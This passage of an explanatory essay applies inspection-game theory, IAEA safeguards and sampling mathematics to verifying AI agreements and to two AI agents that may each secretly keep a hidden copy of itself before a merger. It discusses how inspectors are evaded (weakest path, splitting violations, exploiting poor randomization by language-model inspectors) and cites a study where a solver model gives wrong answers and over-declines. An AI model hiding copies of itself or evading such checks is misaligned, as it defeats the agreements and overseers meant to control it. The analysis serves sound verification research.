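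In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each side usually picks its better option but sometimes picks the worse one, and mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. In a common version, the odds of choosing one option over another are the exponential of the difference in expected payoff. With the numbers above, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 then cuts violations from about 39 to 8 percent and inspections from about 72 to 35 percent. Inspections stay above the 10 percent at which violating and complying would have equal expected payoffs, so complying is still the better option and most inspectees choose it.

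The most recent reply, *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025), replaces the two players with populations. A typical simulation has 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At each step, a citizen compares their result with another citizen's and may copy the other's behaviour if that result was better. Inspectors do the same among themselves, and nobody calculates an equilibrium.

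In an infinitely large population, this produces a cycle. When crime rises, inspectors inspect more and crime falls, then they inspect less and crime rises again. The average crime rate over a cycle is k/r whatever the penalty, and a very heavy penalty can make the peaks higher. In a finite population, chance can end the cycle. A heavy penalty brings the number of criminals close to zero at the low point, and the last few may happen to give up crime. Crime then never returns, because citizens only copy one another.

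Crime also usually dies out when the punishment barely exceeds the proceeds. Nearly every inspector is then inspecting at the peak of the cycle, and once the last idle inspector is gone, the others have no idle inspector to copy. Criminals are most likely to take over at intermediate penalties. When there are extremely few inspectors, the penalty again stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start.

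These results depend heavily on how the simulation works. A single citizen who tried stealing after the inspectors stopped inspecting would do very well, and others would copy them, but the rules do not allow anyone to try something new. The effect of heavy penalties also depends on a scaling rule that divides every payoff difference by the largest possible one. A very large penalty therefore makes inspectors slow to change their behaviour, which gives crime time to die out. We may learn something from the simulation about small communities of imitators, but the paradox still holds for two agents who calculate, like A and B.

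### Who receives the fine

In the Munich ticket game, the company that pays for the checks also keeps the fines. Catching a free rider is therefore worth exactly the fine, so raising the fine raises r as well as the penalty. In Avenhaus's notation, the share of passengers who ride free is e/b, where e is the cost of one check and b is here the whole fine. If, to use invented figures, a check costs €6 and the fine is €60, 10 percent of passengers ride free. Doubling the fine to €120 reduces that share to 5 percent.

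Checks become rarer too, falling from 5 to 2.5 percent of passengers, because the higher fine means fewer checks are needed to protect a €3 fare. After paying for the checks, the company keeps €2.85 per passenger instead of €2.70. In equilibrium, revenue from fines exactly covers the cost of the checks whatever the size of the fine, so a higher fine would not make inspections profitable.

The effect of a heavier penalty on violations therefore depends on whether the inspector gains from it. A longer prison sentence takes years of the prisoner's life and gives the police nothing, so it raises b but not r. A fine paid to the inspector raises both, as would a penalty on A paid to B's side in a merger. But an inspector who profits from catching violators may come to want violations, as Andreozzi's policemen do, or may accuse innocent people.

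Bonuses for good behaviour have the opposite effect, increasing violations, if the inspector has to pay them. Suppose the inspector pays a bonus of 1 whenever an inspection finds the inspectee complying. Inspecting an honest person then costs 2 instead of 1. This makes the inspector less willing to inspect, and the violation rate rises from 1/5 to 2/6, or 33 percent.

Which violator bears the penalty can also matter. Spengler's *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (2014) analyses a game with an inspector, a client who may offer a bribe and an official who may accept it. In equilibrium, heavier penalties on the client alone make corruption more likely. In a pilot experiment, some of the predicted patterns appeared in the averages but not in individual players' choices.

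### Laboratory tests

In the mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced an experimental design to test this prediction. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) reported two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig.

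The participants first earned money in a quiz, so that they had something of their own to lose. Half then became inspectees and half inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round the computer randomly grouped two inspectees with two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one particular inspectee and earned 10 for catching a thief.

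The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment began with the light punishment and the other with the heavy one, so that a change over time would not be mistaken for an effect of the punishment. A thief kept the 5 points even when caught, so b was 1 under the light punishment and 20 under the heavy one. In equilibrium, inspectors would check 83 percent of the time under the light punishment and 20 percent under the heavy one, while theft would stay at 50 percent.

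In both experiments, heavier punishment reduced both theft and inspections, but it reduced theft more. Under the light punishment, inspectors checked less often than in equilibrium, and thieves took advantage of this. Under the heavy one, inspectors checked more often than in equilibrium, and thieves stole less in response. A quantal response equilibrium predicts roughly this pattern. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. Their simulations fit the data best when agents both learn imperfectly from experience and make errors in their decisions.

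The other half of the prediction has held up better. In a later experiment with 200 people and the same kind of theft, stronger incentives for inspectors led to less crime, as the formula k/r implies.

The experimental evidence on fines and bonuses is more complicated. In a common experimental version of the game, an employer decides whether to inspect, an employee decides whether to work, and an employee caught shirking loses the wage. When employers could also reward or punish employees without having inspected them, rewards worked better than sanctions, and employers who had both options relied mainly on rewards. These results do not test the bonus calculation above, in which the inspector pays only after an inspection, but they do suggest that people respond to generosity in ways the payoff table leaves out.

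### Language models as players

If merging agents came closer to perfect rationality than the people in Leipzig, the paradox would apply to them more fully. Current language models do not behave that way. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them, none its maker's most capable, on a game called matching pennies. Two players each pick one of two options, and the first player wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ.

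Foster then raised the first player's prize for one of the two matching outcomes. As in the inspection game, a player's equilibrium strategy should not depend on that player's own payoffs. The first player should still choose each option half the time, while the second player should avoid the option that would give the first player the large prize. But when the prize was eight times the base amount, all six models chose the option with the large prize at least 95 percent of the time. People had done so 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment.

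Some models worked out the equilibrium correctly in their reasoning and then picked one option anyway. This is encouraging for deterrence, at least for now, because a model that responds to its own prizes would probably respond to its own penalties too, though Foster did not test penalties.

The experiment is less encouraging about models as inspectors. Foster asked the same models to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 10 percent, and the other letter the rest of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, when it should have done so about 166 times. An inspector like this, told to check one shipment in ten, would hardly ever check any, so smugglers could expect to get through.

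With a random number generator, the models' average error fell to between one and three percentage points. But in the game, some of them seldom used the generator when the prize was large. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their past play could earn 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff. An AI inspector therefore needs both a source of random numbers and a rule that makes it use them.

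In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models from 2025 play the employee in an inspection game. They played 150 rounds against a computer program that acted as the employer and adapted to their choices. People worked in about 34 percent of rounds, and GPT-5 worked almost exactly as often. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 worked in fewer than 5 percent and earned much less because the program adapted to this. When the instructions told these two models to predict the employer's move first, they worked in 40 and 47 percent of rounds and earned far more. The penalty stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a heavier one would have changed behaviour.

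The paradox can also arise when developers train one AI to check another. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a "solver" that may confidently give a wrong answer and an "auditor" that may check it. In equilibrium, a harsher punishment for the solver reduces auditing and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. They therefore use a separate program to adjust both sides' rewards during training, choosing among eight reward schemes based on the results.

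Agarwal and colleagues tried this on a small coding model. The share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent, but stayed near 60 percent under fixed rewards. On a separate set of problems, the solver again made fewer wrong submissions, but it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems than a version trained with a simple fixed reward. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

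The method also depends on an outsider who can change the payoffs whenever the inspector loses the incentive to inspect. Two merging agents have no such outsider, so any arrangement that maintains this incentive has to be in place before they shut down.

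## Announcing the inspection rule, and the cost of false alarms

An inspector can escape the penalty paradox without an outsider's help if it can bind itself to an inspection rate before the inspectee acts. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, worked out a solution in which the inspector may announce its mixed strategy in advance. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. The inspectee cannot do the same because it has already promised to comply, and announcing that it will cheat one time in five would admit that the promise was false.

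In the earlier example, an undetected violation gains the inspectee 1, the penalty is 4, a visit costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 5 to the inspector. Suppose also that each violation does the inspector 10 of harm, half of which it recovers by catching the violator. If the two sides choose at the same time, the inspector visits 20 percent of the time, the inspectee cheats 20 percent of the time, and the inspector loses 2 on average. If the inspector instead commits to visiting 21 percent of the time, cheating gives the inspectee 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05 on average. The inspectee therefore complies, and the inspector loses only the 0.21 it spends on visits.

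The inspector visits almost exactly as often as before, and the inspectee is no worse off, since its average payoff is zero either way. Unlike in the simultaneous game, the inspector keeps visiting but never finds anything. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, found the same contrast for inspections that can miss a violation. None of the three possible equilibria in their simultaneous game involves certain compliance, but the inspector can induce it by announcing its strategy first.

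Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that in a two-player game, a player who commits to a strategy first does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium when both players choose at the same time. The guarantee fails with three or more players, which would matter if a whole society of AIs merged at once, as Dai imagined.

Moving second can sometimes be better still. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, consider offences that the authorities can see before they decide how hard to investigate, such as oil spills. A polluter who expects a big spill to attract a big investigation has a reason to keep the spill small. An authority that commits to the same effort for every spill gives up this advantage. If the sanction is low enough, it does better to wait, because commitment then deters very little.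 Leshem and Tabbach suggest that this might help explain why violence in Mexico rose after President Calderón's crackdown on drug trafficking in 2006, though they offer the case as an illustration and do not test it. In a merger, B cannot wait and see, because it cannot observe a hidden copy before deciding how hard to inspect.

### Complying at the point of indifference

If the inspector announces exactly 20 percent, cheating and complying both give the inspectee a payoff of zero. In the theory, the inspectee still complies every time, which looks like wishful thinking.

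A shop sale has the same feature. Suppose a customer values a lamp at exactly €50 and the seller, who knows this, names a price. At €50 the customer gains nothing by buying. If the customer would buy only half the time at that price, the seller would do better to ask €49.99. But €49.999 would be better still, and so on, so the seller would have no best price. An equilibrium requires each side to make its best choice, so the only equilibrium is for the seller to ask €50 and the customer to buy.

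The inspector's announcement works the same way. If the inspectee sometimes cheated at an announced inspection rate of 20 percent, the inspector would do better with 20.1 percent, and better still with 20.01, so no rate would be best. Maschler had assumed that an indifferent inspectee does what suits the inspector. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016) derives this behavior from the requirement that the inspectee respond as well as it can to every possible announcement, including those the inspector never makes. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir had already used this argument in 1991. Von Stengel also extends the result to games with several periods, in which the inspectee complies as long as the inspector has visits left.

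In practice, an inspector would add a margin. In the example, raising the rate from 20 to 21 percent costs only 0.01 per inspectee and guards against an inspectee that violates when indifferent. The margin mostly has to cover the inspector's uncertainty about the gain and the penalty. The inspector's own payoffs do not affect the rate it should announce. Ferguson and Melolidakis point out in *On the Inspection Game* that in Maschler's solution, both sides play as they would if only the inspectee's payoffs counted.

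### Accusing the innocent

The model has so far included no false alarms, but a statistical test like the one in material accountancy sometimes produces them. The inspector chooses a cutoff above which a shortfall of plutonium raises an alarm. A lower cutoff detects more thefts but also leads to more false alarms against honest operators.

Avenhaus adds two costs to the model. A false alarm costs the inspectee f, for the disruption and the suspicion, and costs the inspector e. The inspectee's loss, f, is smaller than the penalty b, since an innocent party can hope to clear its name. An honest inspectee now expects −f × α instead of zero, so it complies if

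−f × α > −b × (1 − β) + d × β.

Solving for the detection probability gives

1 − β > (d + f × α) / (b + d).

This is the old threshold with f × α added to the gain from cheating, because false alarms make honesty less rewarding. If d = 1, b = 4 and f = 0.5, a test that accuses 10 percent of honest inspectees raises the threshold from 20 to 21 percent.

False alarms give the inspector another reason not to inspect. Even if visits were free, inspecting an honest party would lower the inspector's payoff by e × α on average, so the simultaneous game again has no equilibrium in which the inspectee always complies. Suppose that a test raises an alarm for 5 percent of honest inspectees and 50 percent of cheats, that a false alarm lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and that detecting a violation rather than missing it raises the payoff by 5. Avenhaus's formula then gives a violation rate of about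 2 percent.

An inspector that moves first can bring this down to zero by committing to inspect every time and announcing how readily it will raise an alarm. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) set out the steps in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*. The inspector first publishes its test procedure, which states which measurements will raise an alarm. The inspectee then decides whether to comply and, if not, how to spread its theft over the period. The measurements follow, and neither side can change its plan during the period. According to Avenhaus and Okada, various international safeguards systems work on this principle.

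Publishing the procedure helps a cheat plan around it. An operator that knows the cutoff for each month may take a little every month and stay below it. Avenhaus and Okada therefore measure β against the inspectee's best way of spreading the theft. For each false-alarm rate, the inspector uses the test with the lowest worst-case β.

### How suspicious the inspector has to be

The result is a curve that gives the lowest β available at each α. An inspector that never raises an alarm has α = 0 and β = 1, and one that always does has α = 1 and β = 0. Raising alarms at random, without looking at the evidence, gives a straight line between these two points. A test that uses the evidence does better, so its curve lies below the line. The curve falls steeply at low α, where the inspector raises an alarm only on the clearest evidence, and then flattens.

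Suppose the hypothetical curve β = (1 − √α)² relates the false-alarm rate, α, to the probability of missing a violation, β. The inspector then detects 19 percent of violations at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 36 percent at 4 percent, and 75 percent at 25 percent.

The inspector should choose the smallest false-alarm probability α that deters violation. A smaller α leads to a violation, which is worse for the inspector than a false alarm even if the violation is detected. A larger α also deters but causes more false alarms. At the smallest deterring α, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. It complies in equilibrium because otherwise the inspector could raise α slightly and make compliance strictly better.

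With d = 1, b = 4 and f = 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.1 × α, and the curve gives a detection probability of 2√α − α. The two are equal when √α is about 0.106, so α is about 1.1 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties and gains, with the same f.

| Penalty (b) | Gain (d) | False-alarm rate needed | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1% | 20% |
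| 2.5 | 2.5 | 9% | 51% |
| 1 | 4 | 35% | 84% |

If the penalty is only a quarter of the gain, the inspector has to accuse more than a third of honest inspectees to deter cheating. Becker worried that severe punishments harm innocent people convicted by mistake. The table shows that weak penalties also endanger the innocent, because the inspector has to act on poor evidence and many more of them come under suspicion.

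Better instruments help most when the penalty is weak. Suppose a new test detects 53 percent of violations at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with 19 percent for the old test. If its detection curve has the same general shape, with a fourth root in place of the square root, the false-alarm rate in the last row falls from 35 to about 10 percent.

When the announced rule works, nobody cheats, so every alarm is false. An inspector that understands this will know that the inspectee is almost certainly innocent whenever an alarm goes off, and may be tempted to let the matter drop. If the inspectee expects that, the rule no longer deters. The inspector therefore has to commit to following up alarms as well as making visits.

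The inspector may also be unsure which row of the table describes the inspectee. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir studied this kind of problem in *Inspector leadership with incomplete information* (1991). Suppose most inspectees have the payoffs in the second row, but a few have those in the last. An alarm rate of 1.1 percent deters only the first kind, and a rate of 35 percent deters both. If the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm, 5 from a detected violation and 10 from an undetected one, the higher rate is better when the chance of meeting the second kind exceeds about 4 percent. A small minority of strongly tempted inspectees can thus lead to many more false alarms against everyone else. An inspector that can tell the two kinds apart, even roughly, can avoid many of these by using different rules for them.

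### Making the announcement believable

An announced inspection rate deters only if the inspectee believes it. The inspectee knows that the inspector would save money by announcing 21 percent and then not inspecting. Since the inspectee sees visits but not their probability, a month without a visit could mean either chance or a broken commitment.

Von Stengel's answer is a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probability the inspectee can verify, and he suggests that a treaty could include a public device of this kind. The difficulty is that the inspectee has to be able to check the draw without learning its result too early. A standard technique from cryptography does both. Suppose that B is to check one of A's hundred storage sites, numbered 0 to 99:

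1. B picks a secret number, say 37, adds a long string of random characters, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the two together. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the number, and B cannot find a different number that fits it.
2. A openly names a number, say 85.
3. The sum is 122, and its last two digits, 22, identify the site. B can work this out, but A cannot, since it does not know the 37.
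4. After the visit, B publishes the 37 and the random characters, and A checks them against the fingerprint.

B cannot control the draw, because it fixed its number before hearing A's, and A can neither control nor predict it. Without the random characters, A could find B's number by computing the fingerprints of all hundred numbers and seeing which one matched. The same procedure can decide whether B makes a visit at all, for instance by requiring one if the result is below 21. B might refuse to reveal its number after skipping a visit, so the agreement has to treat a refusal as a breach. Such a draw would also make up for the poor randomizing that Foster found in current language models. The draw proves where and when B looked, but not that B looked carefully.

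The inspector can also commit itself by paying for visits in advance. If it pays for a year of visits and cannot get a refund, each visit then costs it nothing extra, so the violation rate in the simultaneous game, k/r, falls to zero. This works only if the inspector cannot use its staff for something else, and paying in advance does not remove e, the cost of a false alarm.

A government may be able to prove its total spending on tax audits but not how it divides that budget among taxpayers. Once the returns are in, it may be tempted to divide the budget differently than promised. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that the government can solve this problem by delegating audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on the totals. Because the manager's incentives differ from the government's, the manager can keep a promise that the government would break.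 Leshem and Tabbach also mention employee contracts as a way for an authority to commit itself.

Reputation is of little use to B, which inspects one partner once, and a merger has no third party like the IAEA. But the two agents could build a program, much simpler than the successor, to do part of the IAEA's job. It would hold a prepaid budget, make the random draws, carry out the searches and report the results to both sides. The agents could examine it thoroughly while building it, as they can the successor. Like the government's manager, it would not have its makers' incentive to save the money.

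### Two agents that inspect each other

Before the merger, each agent both inspects and is inspected. A announces how it will search for B's hidden copies, B does the same for A's, and each then decides whether to comply with the other's rule. In the simplest case, A's expected gain from hiding a copy depends on B's rule but not on A's own, so B can calculate its rule from A's payoffs alone, and A can do the same with B's payoffs.

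The evidence would be more ambiguous than a shortfall of plutonium. B might look for large data transfers that A cannot explain, rented computers with no clear purpose, or encrypted files about the size of A. Honest agents also make backups and encrypt files, so a rule strict enough to find most copies would accuse innocent agents too. The rate α includes only honest mistakes of this kind, not accusations provoked by planted evidence.

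If the agents can respond to an alarm only by calling off the merger, an innocent agent loses as much as a guilty one, so f equals b. This matters little when the penalty is strong. For b = 4 and d = 1, the necessary false-alarm rate rises from 1.1 to 1.2 percent, and two honest agents that test each other independently would complete the merger about 98 percent of the time. For b = 1 and d = 4, the rate rises from 35 to 44 percent, and they would complete it only about 31 percent of the time. The agents therefore need a second step between an alarm and calling off the merger, such as a closer search of the suspicious computers, so that an innocent agent loses less than a guilty one.

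Even if the agents' inspection rules do not interact, an accused agent could accuse the other in return as a bargaining move. To prevent this, each could publish a fingerprint of its findings before either reveals them, as in the random draw.

An announcement can only influence decisions that A has yet to make, and A may have sent a copy away years earlier. But A still has to decide whether to keep the copy. B could announce its rule, give A a month to declare or delete any copies without penalty, and then begin to search. A would delete a copy it could still reach if the rule made keeping it not worth the risk. If A cannot reach the copy, A can at least declare it and let B adjust the terms.

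After both agents have shut down, the successor becomes the inspector. It can lead more easily than A or B could, because its inspection rule can be part of the design that both agents examine before they hand anything over. A can then read the rule instead of trusting an announcement. The design has to fix the rule separately from the successor's other goals. A successor that weighed each search against other uses for the money would face the same temptation as any other inspector and stop searching once it believed that A had complied.

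## What detection costs: random sampling, weakest links and undeclared places

The number of items an inspector must check to reach the deterrence threshold depends largely on how many the violator has to tamper with. In the cask example, an inspector who checks ten casks out of a hundred has a 10 percent chance of finding the one the state has emptied. If the state had to empty five casks to get enough plutonium, ten checks would find at least one of them about 42 percent of the time.

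### Drawing a sample

Suppose there are M items, a violator has falsified r of them, and the inspector picks n at random and checks each one. The chance that the first falsified item escapes the sample is 1 − n/M. If it does, all n checks fall on the other M − 1 items, so the chance that the second also escapes is 1 − n/(M − 1). Going through all r falsified items in this way and multiplying the results gives the chance that the inspector finds none of them. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

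1 − (1 − n/M) × (1 − n/(M − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(M − r + 1)).

If one of M items is falsified, an inspector who checks n of them at random has an n/M chance of finding it, so a 90 percent chance with 1,000 items requires 900 checks. If ten of the 1,000 are falsified, a little over 200 checks give the same chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors usually work backwards, from the chance they want to the number of checks. For this, the IAEA (2022) gives an approximation in its glossary of safeguards terms. If β is the chance of missing the violation that the inspector is willing to accept, the number of checks is

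n = M × (1 − β^(1/r)),

rounded up. The table applies it to 1,000 items.

| Falsified items | Checks for a 20% chance | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| 2 | 106 | 293 | 684 |
| 10 | 23 | 67 | 206 |
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 46 |

The number of checks a larger collection needs depends on whether a violator has to falsify a certain share of the items or only a certain number. If the share is 1 percent, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one falsified item takes 206 random checks among 1,000 items and only 228 among 10,000. For the same reason, a poll of a large country needs few more respondents than a poll of a small one. But if falsifying a single item is enough to do the harm, a collection ten times larger needs ten times as many checks for the same chance of detection.

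A check may also fail to recognize a falsified item. If it succeeds with probability κ (the Greek letter kappa), the inspector exposes any given falsified item with probability κ × n/M. When the sample is a small part of the whole, the chance of finding at least one of r falsified items is close to

1 − (1 − κ × n/M)^r.

If checks never miss a falsified item, randomly checking 200 of 1,000 items finds at least one of ten falsified items 89 percent of the time. If each check detects a falsified item only half the time (κ = 0.5), the figure falls to 65 percent. Extra checks can make up part of the difference. Checking an item twice helps if the first check missed the change by chance, but not if the instrument cannot register that kind of change.

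Safeguards inspectors therefore plan for large and small shortfalls separately. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the inspector wants a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms. A thief who empties cans has to empty four. The inspector has to check 438 cans to have a 90 percent chance of finding one of them, but a quick radiation reading will show that a can is empty. A thief who takes only a tenth of the plutonium from each can has to open forty. The inspector then needs to check only 56 cans, but has to measure each one precisely. The inspector can cover both cases by taking quick readings from 438 cans and measuring 56 of them precisely, which the IAEA calls a nested sampling plan.

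### The numbers that the IAEA uses

The IAEA's *significant quantity* of plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The significant quantity determines r because it sets how much a violator has to take. About 1 percent of spent fuel is plutonium, so a cask with ten tonnes of fuel contains around 100 kilograms, far more than a state would need. Sampling works poorly when a violator needs only one cask. This is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras, which can cover every cask at once.

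Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary equipment could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days. Starting from spent fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. Material that a state could convert quickly therefore needs more frequent checks.

When the IAEA plans its work in a country, it can set a target for the chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Its usual levels for sampling are 20, 50 and 90 percent, which it calls low, medium and high. By the threshold formula, a 20 percent chance of detection deters a state only if the penalty it faces is more than four times its gain. At 50 percent the penalty must exceed the gain, and at 90 percent it must exceed a ninth of the gain. The IAEA keeps judgements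 about a state's intentions out of its analysis of how that state could acquire material, so the targets are not estimates of what would deter a particular government.

The real chance of detection may be lower than the target, because the sampling formula gives only the chance of picking a falsified item, and the inspector still has to recognize it. The IAEA also expects violators to prepare for inspections, sometimes long before they take anything. They may falsify records, replace missing items with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection. Inspectors can counter borrowing by visiting both plants on the same day, but only if they know about both.

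### Warheads among satellites

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for checking. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, examines how to look for a warhead hidden in a large constellation, using 7,852 of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites as the example. An inspecting satellite would approach each target, fire a beam of high-energy photons at it and count the neutrons that came back. The photons would split uranium or plutonium atoms, and the explosive around a warhead's core would slow the released neutrons, producing a pattern not seen from an ordinary satellite. In Huber's simulations, one check detects a warhead 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags an ordinary satellite once in a thousand. A closer second inspection would then clear the satellites flagged by mistake.

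Checking every satellite within five years would take 69 inspecting satellites and give a 90 percent chance of finding a single warhead. Checking a random tenth would still take about 17, a quarter as many, because even a small sample is scattered over many different orbits. With κ = 0.9 and a tenth of the constellation checked, the chance of finding at least one of five warheads is 1 − (1 − 0.09)^5, or a little over 37 percent.

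Huber suggests that a 37 percent chance of discovery may be quite enough to deter a government. By the threshold formula, it is enough if the penalty is more than about 1.7 times the gain. But a government that hides only one warhead faces a 9 percent chance of discovery, so the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. The treaty's members would have to decide which number of warheads to plan for, as the IAEA did with its significant quantity. One warhead might be worth hiding, since a single detonation would promptly reach about a fifth of the region in which low-orbiting satellites fly. Other governments would also learn less from a clean result than they might infer from the 37 percent figure. If every number of warheads seemed equally likely beforehand, finding none in a tenth of the constellation would justify only 43 percent confidence that there are at most five.

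The plan depends on a powerful laser that is not yet ready for space, and on an agreement that lets inspectors come within a few kilometres of other countries' satellites. The inspectors' workloads are also very uneven. In the fleet of 69, the median inspector visits 141 satellites, but some visit only one, because few other satellites fly in similar orbits. Huber calculates that checking 67 awkward satellites, less than 1 percent of the constellation, by other methods, such as ground inspections before launch, would reduce the fleet by 11 inspectors. But if nobody checked those satellites, a government could hide a warhead on one of them.

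### The path least likely to be caught

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on large AI systems, which need thousands of specialized chips running for months. An inspector would have to confirm four things: that owners describe their use of the chips accurately, that those uses obey the rules, that nobody uses known data centres for anything undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres. Someone who wants to break the rules has to get past only one of these checks, and will choose the one least likely to catch them.

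Suppose the inspector detects violations of the first three kinds 90 percent of the time and hidden data centres 10 percent of the time. The average is 70 percent, but a violator who knows these figures will build a hidden data centre and face only a 10 percent chance of detection. Raising the other three figures to 99 percent would not change that chance, while improving the search for hidden data centres from 10 to 30 percent would triple it.

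Baker and colleagues describe this as an approximation, since the least-guarded path may also be the most expensive one. In the cask example, the gain is 10 and the penalty 50. If a secret route costs the state 6 whether or not it succeeds, the gain falls to 4 and the loss after detection rises to 56, so the threshold drops from 16.7 to 6.7 percent. An inspector can therefore accept a lower detection probability on a costly path, as long as it reaches that path's own threshold.

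A violator could also split a violation between two paths, keeping each part below the inspector's limit. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the limit on each path to allow for this.

A state following a single path has to avoid detection at every step, which helps the inspector. The IAEA gives the example of a state that diverts declared spent fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. If the inspector has an independent 20 percent chance of detecting each step, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent.

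Using several independent methods of inspection also raises the chance of detection. If two methods each have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre, together they have a 51 percent chance. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent methods. Three monitor the chips, using security features built into them, devices that read the data passing between them, or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, but much of the technology for the first three does not exist yet or is too easy to defeat.

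### Places that are not on the list

The sampling formula assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the M items. If the violation is somewhere not on the list, checking every listed item will not find it. An inspector who does not know M also cannot calculate n/M, and so cannot tell how close the inspections come to the threshold.

Iraq showed how large this gap could be. It had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), they went to two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but nobody gave the IAEA hard information. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered an undeclared nuclear programme alongside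 the declared one. However carefully the earlier inspectors had measured the declared material, they would have learned nothing about the rest of Tuwaitha or about sites elsewhere.

Even the new inspectors did not find everything at once. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Iraq described its Al Atheer site as a materials production centre until October 1991, when it admitted that it had also built the site for weapons work. In August 1995 Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country. His departure led Iraq to disclose much that inspectors had not uncovered in four years of searching, including details of its uranium enrichment and of the explosive part of the bomb. This supports the case for whistleblowers as a separate method.

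The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, which it began in 1993 and hoped to finish in two years. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct, and the programme was meant to let them check whether it was complete as well. The IAEA already had the legal authority for some of the new measures, but others needed each state's consent. These became the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* dates to 15 May 1997. A state that accepts it has to report much more about its nuclear activities and let inspectors into places beyond its declared facilities. The IAEA also began to look at each state's nuclear industry as a whole instead of one plant at a time.

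The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reports that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force by the end of June 2025. The IAEA's strongest conclusion about a state is that all its nuclear material, declared or not, remains in peaceful use. For 2024, it reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both the protocol and full safeguards. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Questions about undeclared material can stay open for decades. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responds to its governing board's request to assess "the possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material" in that country.

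The IAEA can calculate the chance that its sampling would have revealed a theft from a store of plutonium, which might be 90 percent for a theft of 8 kilograms. It cannot do this for a secret plant, because it has no list of possible sites to sample from. It can report only that it has found no indication of such a plant, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a real plant would have been to leave a sign that somebody noticed.

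An inspector can sometimes avoid an unlimited search by counting something that a hidden site would need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track AI chips through the supply chain rather than depend on finding secret data centres. A data centre could be almost anywhere, but only a few factories make the chips. If inspectors record every chip as it leaves the factory, they know the total number, M, and a missing chip leaves a shortfall, as missing plutonium does. They still have to find the chips sold before tracking began. They may also have to watch quite small data centres, because developers are getting better at training one AI system across several sites.

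### Looking for a hidden copy

Agent B has a much harder detection problem than the IAEA. A violator has to take 8 kilograms of plutonium, but a single copy of A may be enough to undermine the merger, so r is 1. There is no practical limit to the places where A could keep a copy, so the formula has no usable value for M. The value of κ is also low, because an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file of the same size. If B sampled storage devices at random, it would have almost no chance of finding a copy.

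B can do better by changing what counts as a violation. Suppose the agreement requires A to declare every machine and account that it controls, and treats any undeclared one as a breach whatever it contains. B then only has to recognize that a machine is missing from the declaration, not that it holds a copy, so κ is much higher. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors similarly treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. The rule still works only if B finds the machine.

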